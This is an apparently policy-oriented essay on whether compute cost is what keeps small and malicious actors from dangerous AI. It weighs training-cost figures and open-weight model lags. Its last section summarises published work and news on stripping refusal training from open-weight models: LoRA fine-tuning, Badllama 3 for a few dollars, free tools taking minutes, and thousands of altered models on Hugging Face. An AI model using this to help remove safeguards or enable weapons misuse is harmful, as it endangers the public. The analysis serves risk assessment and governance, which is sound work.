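# Is compute cost what stops small and malicious actors from getting dangerous AI?

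## What it means for compute to be the binding barrier

Compute is the computing power used to build, adapt and run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The companies with the most capable models spend amounts on it that few others could match, but the price of a given amount of compute keeps falling. The expense may be keeping the most capable systems away from lone individuals, criminals and extremist groups. If so, they will eventually gain access as the price falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make roughly this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to spread as the cost of matching those models drops. They advise governments to oversee the biggest spenders and to prepare before the capabilities spread.

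Another argument makes the price of compute look much less important. Small actors cannot afford to train a leading model, but they do not need to, because some companies publish capable models that anyone can download and adapt for little money. A small actor who does this will run out of something else, such as skill, before running out of compute. If so, cheaper compute would add little to the harm that small actors can do. This argument depends on what makes one of a project's several inputs the one that holds it back, which everyday talk of "barriers" leaves vague.

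### Models, weights and where the compute goes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. When training ends, the weights contain nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone with access to them can copy them.

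AI models require compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as a run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, during which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller body of data, to make it better at some task or change how it behaves. It takes far less compute than pre-training but a good deal of human labour. Inference is running a finished model to get an answer. Each answer takes little compute, though newer "reasoning" systems use more because they generate long intermediate steps before answering.

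Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialised labour and compute, according to Bengio and colleagues. They cite a reported cost of only about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A small actor benefits from that difference only if it can get hold of a pre-trained model. Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, then run and modify on their own or rented machines. Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who has the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall a copy. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests.

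### Binding, necessary, expensive

The idea of a binding constraint, as used here, comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) was written for governments of poor countries that faced many economic distortions but had the political capital to fix only a few. It assigns each distortion a multiplier, λ, which measures how much welfare would rise if the government reduced that distortion slightly, leaving aside interactions with the others. If a constraint does not bind, its λ is zero, and effort spent on it is wasted. The paper therefore advises governments to look for the distortion with the largest λ.

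For misuse, an input is the binding barrier for an actor if having more of it, with every other input held fixed, would let the actor do something it cannot do now.

An input can be necessary without being the binding barrier. AI models can't run without chips, but they can't run without electricity either, and nobody thinks the electricity bill is what stops a terrorist from getting a weapon. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare countries that expanded schooling after 1970. Thailand made the least progress of the group, and by 2005 had only reached Ghana's 2000 level of schooling, yet its income per head boomed while Ghana's stagnated. A country needs educated workers to grow, but adding more helps only where skill is scarcer than the other things growth requires. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint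 to Growth*, draw on more than a decade of such diagnoses and report that a shortage of finance is often hard to disprove, presumably because everything needs money. Everything in AI needs compute, so it is always possible to suspect a shortage of compute in the same way.

An input can also be expensive without binding. Hausmann and colleagues give the example of a country with very high taxes on foreign borrowing. Abolishing the tax may do almost nothing for growth if firms have no investments they want to make.

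Two inputs can bind jointly. Suppose a project needs two units of compute and two of skill, and the actor has one of each. Adding only compute or only skill achieves nothing, so by the definition above neither is the binding barrier, even though the actor could proceed with more of both. "Compute is not the binding barrier" is therefore a weaker claim than "compute does not matter". It applies only while the actor's other inputs stay as they are, and a change in one of them can make the price of compute matter.

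### The minimum rule, with an invented example

The simplest formal version treats a project like a recipe with fixed proportions:

$$Y=\min\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1},\ \frac{x_2}{a_2},\ \dots,\ \frac{x_n}{a_n}\right)$$

Here *Y* is the number of projects the actor can complete, each *x* is the amount of one input the actor can get, and each *a* is the amount of that input one project takes. The smallest ratio *x*/*a* sets *Y*. Raising any other ratio does not change *Y*, which is what a λ of zero means.

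Now suppose an actor with $50,000 wants to adapt an open-weight model for some harmful purpose. The job takes $500 of compute and one skilled engineer, but no such engineer will work for this actor at any price it can pay. The actor can afford compute for 100 such jobs but has engineers for none, so *Y* is the minimum of 100 and 0, which is 0. Halving the price of compute would make *Y* the minimum of 200 and 0, which is still 0, and even free compute would not help. If an engineer did volunteer, the actor could complete one job, and compute would prevent that job only if its price rose more than a hundredfold.

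That example assumes the engineer is unavailable. If the engineer is available but expensive, both inputs draw on the same $50,000 budget and the result is less clear-cut. Suppose the engineer charges $49,600 and the compute costs $500, which leaves the actor $100 short. Halving the price of compute would save $250, and the project could go ahead. Compute is therefore binding by the definition, even though it is only 1% of the total cost.

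The definition still holds in this example, but for a whole population of actors it is more useful to measure how many more of them could afford the project after a change. If 10,000 would-be offenders had budgets spread evenly between nothing and $100,000, halving the price of compute would lower the threshold from $50,100 to $49,850 and let in about 25 more of them. Halving the engineer's fee would lower it to $25,300 and let in about 2,480 more. Both inputs bind for some actors, but a government that could make only one of them scarcer should clearly choose the engineer's labor.

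### If compute can buy the engineer

The minimum rule assumes that no amount of one input makes up for a lack of another. Economists relax this with a function that has an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to describe research at large AI companies, with *K* for research compute, *L* for intellectual labour and γ for the weight on compute:

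$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

As σ falls towards zero, this approaches the minimum rule. If σ is one or less, an actor with no labour produces nothing, however much compute it has. Above one, compute can replace the missing labour, but inefficiently.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute as a raw quantity, σ was 2.58, which means compute and staff substitute easily for each other. At that value and with equal weights, an organisation with compute and no staff would still produce about a third as much as one with both. When they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allowed, σ was indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption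 that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They also describe some of the best-staffed organisations in the field, so they tell us very little about a criminal group with one downloaded model. The second result arises because experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, which doesn't affect someone adapting a model of fixed size.

More useful for small actors is another piece of the same model. Whitfill and Wu write labour as the sum of human researchers and AI workers:

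$$L=H+\frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

*H* is the number of people, *K*<sub>inf</sub> the compute available for inference, *A* the efficiency of the algorithms, and *c* the compute needed to run one AI worker that can do a person's job. When *H* is zero, all labour is bought as compute. Cheaper compute then increases both inputs, labour and compute, so it matters even under the strict minimum rule.

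Suppose the actor with $50,000 and no engineer could use a model that does the engineer's part, clumsily and with many failed attempts, for $80,000 of inference at today's prices. The whole job now costs $80,500, all of it for compute, which is more than the actor has. Halving the price of compute, which achieved nothing in the first version of the example, would now lower the total to $40,250 and bring the job within the actor's budget.

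This depends on the AI model being able to do *all* of the engineer's part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later model of AI research, treats research tasks as complements and distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency yields more AI work per unit of compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only a human can do. A lower chip price resembles greater efficiency and has no direct effect on capability. If one task in ten still needs a competent person, an actor without one gets no result, even after paying heavily for the other nine. How much of the skilled work AI can already take over is a factual question, and the whole argument probably depends on it more than on any other.

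### What makes AI dangerous, and the ways to get it

A model is dangerous in an actor's hands if it lets that actor do serious harm they could not have done with other available means, such as textbooks, search engines, hired help and weaker models. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar comparison for the release of open-weight models, based on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing technology already poses. They warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

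The same model can therefore be dangerous in a novice's hands and add nothing for an expert, or the reverse if only an expert can use what it offers. Being dangerous is also different from being at the frontier. More compute most directly improves performance, which Pilz and colleagues define narrowly as a score on the task the model trained on, such as predicting the next word. Capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, increase with performance but may appear abruptly. If a harmful capability appears at a fixed level of performance, a model that reaches that level stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on, while the cost of training another like it keeps falling, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect.

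An actor can get such a model in three ways. The first is to train one, which takes the most compute. Pilz and colleagues note that even a large supply of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at scale is a hard engineering problem that needs talented researchers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes the necessary know-how as spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads.

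A small actor can adapt an open-weight model, or run it as it is, instead of training its own. The developer has already paid for pre-training, and the actor can use the model without going through a company. Someone who stole a model's weights would be in much the same position, with a more capable model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

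An actor can also use a model that someone else runs, through a website or a programming interface. The provider owns the chips and charges by use. The obstacle here is permission, since the provider can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through the same interface, so an actor can adapt a model without having a copy of it.

### Who counts as small

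Security researchers grade attackers by their capabilities. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues built a framework that does this for protecting model weights, and RAND now applies it, with five levels of operational capacity, to protecting research know-how. Budget and skill matter most in judging whether the price of compute stops an attacker, and attackers with more of one do not always have more of the other.

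A lone individual has perhaps a few thousand dollars and their own knowledge, so they can afford the $500 job but not the second engineer. A criminal group may have a hundred times as much money and can buy some skills from other criminals, but it works for profit and will drop a method that costs more than it brings in. A well-funded non-state group, such as an extremist organisation with wealthy backers, might spend millions, but would struggle to find specialists who are competent and willing, and to keep them secret.

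Unlike the other actors, the small company may have no malicious purpose, but it could still do harm through carelessness or by publishing something that others misuse. It can advertise for engineers, rent chips under its own name and ask for help. It is therefore the actor most likely to be limited by compute rather than skill, so a finding that compute does not bind for terrorists would not automatically apply to a start-up with twelve good engineers.

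### The argument, and what would refute it

With these terms in place the argument has three premises:

1. Training a frontier model costs more than small actors can pay.
2. They need not train one, because they can adapt published models cheaply.
3. When they adapt and use such models, something other than compute runs out first.

The conclusion is that cheaper compute adds little to misuse by small actors.

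The first premise would be false if someone trained a model about as good as the best of its time on a small actor's budget, including the cost of failed runs and salaries. A cheap model trained on the outputs of an expensive one would be weaker evidence against the premise, because someone else paid to develop the expensive model. Old models becoming cheap to reproduce would not refute the premise, but it would weaken the argument if one of those models was already dangerous.

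The second premise would be weakened if open-weight models lacked the harmful capability and adding it cost more than small actors can afford. It would also be weakened if safeguards on these models held up against a determined user, or if the leading developers stopped publishing weights. Any of these would push small actors back towards training their own models, which takes expensive compute, or towards using hosted models, where the provider decides what to allow.

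The third premise is the hardest to test, and the economists' checklist helps. Santos and Hani adapt four signs that an input binds from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). If compute were what small malicious actors lack, they would pay well above the ordinary price for it, and misuse would rise when they got more of it. They would also try to get round the shortage, for example by stealing access to other people's machines. Finally, harmful uses that need little compute would be common and those that need a lot would be rare, much as a place with many camels and few hippos is probably short of water. The opposite pattern, in which people with ample compute still fail for lack of skill or materials, would support the premise.

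All four signs are hard to interpret here. Offenders do not publish accounts, and chips have become cheaper while models have improved, so a rise in misuse after a fall in chip prices could be due to the lower prices, the better models or something else.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if compute is a poor substitute for whatever the actor runs short of. The second version of the $50,000 example shows that logic alone doesn't guarantee this. The conclusion also requires that the harm depend on whether an actor can act at all, rather than on how much it can do. A fraud gang that already has its engineer, its model and its victims' addresses may still be limited by the cost of inference in how many people it can cheat.

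Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, accept much of the second premise but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider a range of small non-state groups that differ in how much they would gain, on balance, from a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost of getting a model that can coach the attackers. It may also help states monitor and retaliate, but they judge that the attackers benefit more, so the net gain from attacking rises across the groups and some that would have held back go ahead. Their reasoning is theoretical, and they add that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for such an attack.

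The claim seems right about the direction of the shift, and the 25 people in the invented population above are the ones it predicts. The size of the shift depends on how much of the marginal group's total costs the computing bill makes up. Some of the savings that Chan and colleagues have in mind do not come from cheaper chips. For example, artificially generated training data would spare a group the work of assembling a specialised dataset, and so would relax a constraint on labour and expertise.

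## Training a frontier model from scratch

The first premise is that training a frontier model costs more than small actors can pay. Published figures for that cost differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they include different expenses. The narrowest figures include only the final training run, which produces the model the company releases, while the widest include everything a company spends on research in a year.

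### What the leading companies spend

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of final training runs by charging each run for the share of its chips' working life that it used up. On that measure, the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, put hardware at 47–67% of the cost of developing such models, research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held.

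By July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Epoch estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A tenfold rise in a little over three years means the cost doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a much faster rate of 3.5 times a year, which would have multiplied the cost more than sixtyfold since GPT-4. The estimates for recent models are probably the least reliable, because the companies no longer publish what an outsider would need to check them. Pilz and colleagues had already complained that leading developers would not share even a model's architecture or the compute it used.

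Company accounts are firmer, though they cover more than training. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's spending on training its models in 2025 at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending pays for serving customers. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

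### The final run and everything before it

Before a final run, a developer tries out ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that spending goes to this preparation. For OpenAI, they used Epoch's earlier estimates. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research compute from the documents each published when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, then estimated the cost of the final runs for each company's released models.

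| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

So a company that wants to reach the frontier on its own should expect to pay for compute several times over before it has a model. These figures exclude salaries.

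If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that follows others might skip many of the experiments by learning the answers from a rival's papers, rumours or the rival's model. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction. Anthropic has also accused it of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and counted more than 13 million exchanges that MiniMax drew from Claude models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are left out. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

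MiniMax and Z.ai are small compared with OpenAI, and they trained models that were within months of the frontier. Each still spent well over $100 million a year on research compute, several hundred times what a criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could spend.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure on the other side is the training cost of about $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and finished pre-training in under two months. It counted about 2.8 million chip-hours in all, which it priced at an assumed rent of $2 each. Many readers took this as the price of building a rival to the best American models.

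As the price of a final run, the figure holds up. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars like this:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed at about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used. At 25% utilisation, the run would take 2.4 million chip-hours and cost about $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

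That figure is far too low to be the full cost of developing V3, though, and DeepSeek did not present it that way. The technical report states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as they did at the three companies in the table, that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. This is a rough guess, since DeepSeek has published no such accounts, but it gives an idea of how much the usual reading of the figure understates the cost.

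V3 is still the hardest case to reconcile with the first premise, because a final training run costing about $6 million produced a model not far behind the best of its day. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, gives V3 133. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI had released a month earlier scores 129, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two months after V3, scores 142.

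A lone individual or an ordinary criminal gang could not have paid for that run. An extremist group with wealthy backers might have found the money for the compute, but probably not the engineers. A start-up with investors could have found both. The premise therefore holds well for the malicious small actors but less well for the small company.

### From dollars to operations to performance

A cost that is out of reach today need not stay there. Pilz and colleagues describe how it changes with two functions. The first, *f<sub>h</sub>*, converts a developer's spending *i* into a number of operations *b*. The second, *f<sub>a</sub>*, converts those operations into the performance *p* of the trained model:

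$$b=f_h(i),\qquad p=f_a(b)=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

More money buys more operations, and more operations give better performance, so *p* rises with *i*. Both functions also improve from year to year. Better or cheaper chips raise *f<sub>h</sub>*, and better algorithms raise *f<sub>a</sub>*. The same budget therefore buys a better model next year than it does now:

$$f_a^{\,t+1}\big(f_h^{\,t+1}(i)\big)>f_a^{\,t}\big(f_h^{\,t}(i)\big)$$

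A fixed budget buys more performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The access effect follows from it. If a level of performance costs $10 million this year, a developer who wants only that level can spend less next year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

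The model also explains why the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. On any given date, everyone faces the same two functions, so the developer that spends the most has the best AI model. If a capability appears once performance passes some threshold, that developer reaches it first. Others reach it later, when the cost has fallen to within their budgets, and by then the leader has advanced further. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls this delay the critical period, because governments and defenders can use it to prepare.

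All this assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and each can use only the models it has trained. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and keep some of their algorithms secret, so their lead should be wider than the simple model predicts. But some harmful tasks may have a performance ceiling, which would narrow the lead. For example, computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so everyone else has caught up and a bigger budget no longer helps.

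Some dangerous capabilities may also need very little compute from the start. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as many operations as training GPT-3, which would cost around $5,000 at GPT-3's price per operation. Pilz and colleagues think similar specialised models could help with biological weapons, although they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. An individual could already afford the compute for such specialised models, so the first premise is no reason to worry less about them.

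### How long a small actor would wait

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, which is about what OpenAI reportedly paid for GPT-4, and an actor has $100,000. The cost is 1,000 times too high. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it has fallen from *C* to *C*/*r<sup>t</sup>*, and it meets the actor's budget *B* when

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r}$$

Halving the price of chips, once, halves *C*. That shortens the wait by ln 2/ln *r*, whatever the size of the gap.

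| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait if chip prices stay fixed | Time saved by halving chip prices once | Wait if chips also improve by 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 8 months | 4.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 3 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2 months | 1.5 years |

The last column adds the improvement in chips' operations per dollar that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, which came in spurts but averaged 49% a year. If chips improved but algorithms did not, the actor would wait about 17 years. Most of the access effect comes from algorithms, and cheaper chips would not speed up their improvement unless developers used the extra compute for research.

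Cutting the cost from 1,000 to 1 takes about ten halvings, so halving the chip price once removes about a tenth of the wait. It removes a larger share for an actor with more money. With $10 million and costs falling sixfold a year, the wait is 1.3 years, and halving the chip price shortens it by five months, or nearly a third. At the halved price, a company with $50 million could start at once. Chip prices matter most to actors that can almost afford the run already, which in practice means companies with investors.

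*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) reports a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold each year. Kembery estimates that, at this rate, training a model equal to the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029.

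If the cost of the largest runs keeps growing 3.5 times a year, then by the time our actor can afford the old capability, 3.9 years from now, a leading run will cost about $12 billion. That will be about 125,000 times the actor's budget, up from 1,000 times today. The first premise is therefore safest as a claim that small actors do not catch up with the frontier by waiting. But the leader's progress does not help a defender who still has not fixed what the old capability can exploit.

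The calculation also leaves out staff, who do not become cheaper as algorithms improve.

### The disagreement over algorithms

The correct row of the table depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. Kembery cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months. That means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.8. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and other colleagues estimated a factor of around six a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published an analysis that argued for a factor of 16 to 60.

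The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text. The *Rosetta Stone* paper puts models on a common scale built from many benchmarks, so it also captures gains from the training that follows pre-training. MIRI's analysis measures how much less compute a developer needs to catch up to a score that someone else has already reached. Unlike the pioneer, that developer knows the score can be reached, has a good idea how, and may be able to train on the pioneer's outputs.

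I don't think MIRI's higher rates can be taken at face value for small actors, even though small actors are always catching up, because some of that speed depends on access to a better model. An actor who can question a better model at length, or download it, already has much of what it wanted and has less reason to train its own. The lower rates are more realistic for an actor without that access.

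Comparing individual models is an unreliable way to estimate these rates. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, took less than a sixth as many operations to train and scored seven points higher. That implies an efficiency gain of at least 2.8 times a year. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the operations, only three months after it. That would imply a gain of nearly 4,000 times a year, which is absurd. The comparison shows only that two companies can use very different numbers of operations to reach the same score at about the same time.

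Better data accounts for some of these differences. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B is comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data (Stanford HAI, 2026). The result is limited to those benchmarks, and a small model can do well on familiar tests but fall short on other tasks.

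The estimates imply that the actor with $100,000 would have to wait from under two years to about seven to train the model itself. That range is wide for anyone planning defences, but even its low end is longer than the wait for a model that someone else has trained and published.

### The shorter wait for a published model

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of it. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

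*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The gap may since have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

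These lags probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cannot tell from its results whether open models will match them as quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. That gap is consistent with a lag of a few months, because models now improve a lot in that time.

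In every row of the table, the actor with $100,000 could download the model before being able to afford to train it, even if the true lag were a year. Halving the price of chips would let this actor train the model sooner, but still only after the model was free to download.

The price of compute could still matter indirectly, through the companies that publish the models. OpenAI spent about 18 times as much on final runs as Z.ai did in the periods that Denain and Wu compared. Under the waiting-time formula, that gap gives a lag of 1.6 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and eight months even if it improves 60-fold. The measured lags are mostly shorter. The comparison is crude because it uses company totals rather than single runs, but it suggests that publishers of open models gain a good deal from following closely behind the leaders, through distillation or copying what works.

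Cheaper chips would not obviously shorten that lag. If the price halves for everyone, Z.ai and OpenAI can each buy twice as many operations, so the ratio between them stays at 18. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the lag depends only on that ratio and on the speed of progress. Cheaper chips would still let both companies reach each capability sooner, so the published version would arrive sooner too. The lag would shrink only if the followers' compute became cheaper relative to the leaders', or if the followers raised their spending faster than the leaders did.

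If every company near the frontier stopped publishing its weights, a small actor with no other source of weights would again face the waits in the table. A cheaper chip would then shorten those waits by a few months.

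## Removing the safeguards of an open-weight model

The second premise, that small actors can adapt a published model cheaply, covers two different jobs. Safeguard removal changes a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, without teaching it anything new. Capability training tries to make the model better at a dangerous task than it was on release. Safeguard removal is far cheaper, and for many models someone has already done it.

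### Why refusals come off so easily

A model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this, and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Refusal training comes later and uses much less data. It changes which requests the model will answer but leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who wrote that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities. A little more fine-tuning can then restore the hidden capability.

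Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safeguards. If a company can weaken refusals while adapting a model to its own documents, someone trying to remove them should not need to spend much.

Developers also put safeguards around a model, such as filters that check requests and answers. Customers of a hosted service have to go through these filters, but a person who runs their own copy can leave them out, which takes no compute.

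### From $200 to a few minutes

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2-Chat was the leading open-weight model, and Meta had put a lot of work into its safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training after spending less than $200 on training examples and the rent of a single chip. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and five afterwards. Its scores on two general tests each rose by a point.

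Nine months later, Volkov (2024) did the same to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in *Badllama 3*, taking 45 minutes on one rented chip and spending under $2.50. He altered a smaller version in half an hour on a free online service. By his count, the job took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The two dollar figures aren't quite comparable, because Volkov reused training examples that he and his collaborators already had. But the fall in chip-hours came from better methods, not cheaper chips.

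By May 2026, removing a model's safeguards no longer required a researcher. Journalists at the Financial Times used free software to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about weapons that the original had refused. Google told the newspaper that this was a known problem for all open models. The software's developer claimed to have altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By Volkov's account, the public waited 20 days for a good altered copy of Llama 3 in 2024.

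Removing safeguards now takes less skill as well as less compute. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says the work once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now takes a $400 laptop. In the invented example with the $50,000 budget, free software now does the engineer's job. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still noted that many users would lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it raised concerns about highly motivated attackers. Lack of skill now looks like a weak obstacle to removing safeguards, though it may still hinder the rest of a harmful project.

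At $2.50, halving the price of compute would save the actor $1.25. Even a lone individual with a few thousand dollars would not notice.

### Copies that someone else has altered

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to spend even the ten minutes, because Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosts thousands of altered ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories there connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models. The rest included compressed copies, which need less powerful hardware, and merged models.

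Other counts use different definitions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026, based on labels chosen by their uploaders. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models a year earlier, but that total includes Mistral 7B, an ordinary release with 20 million downloads, which Volkov lists among the models that never had safety training. So comparing 11,598 with 12,360 does not show that growth has stalled. WXXI News has a better measure of growth because it tracks one type of altered model, which rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026.

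The developer of the software that the Financial Times used says people have downloaded models made with it 13 million times. That is his own figure, and it doesn't measure how many people use the models or how many use them for crime. Evidence of what people do with the models is mostly anecdotal, because they run on private machines that developers can't monitor. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research an attack. It also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for police training.

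An actor who downloads an altered copy pays nothing for adaptation and needs no compute for it. Under the minimum rule, the price of compute therefore can't hold up this stage of the project, even if chips become ten times more expensive. Only one person has to alter the model and publish the result, and Tse and colleagues warn that a single modification can reach a large number of users this way.

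Some of those users never handle a model file. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that built in, recommended or defaulted to an altered model. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that one company sells access to altered models through a web page. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers, but it does not yet have robust identity checks. Its customers still need its permission to use the models, but its selling point is that the models don't refuse requests.

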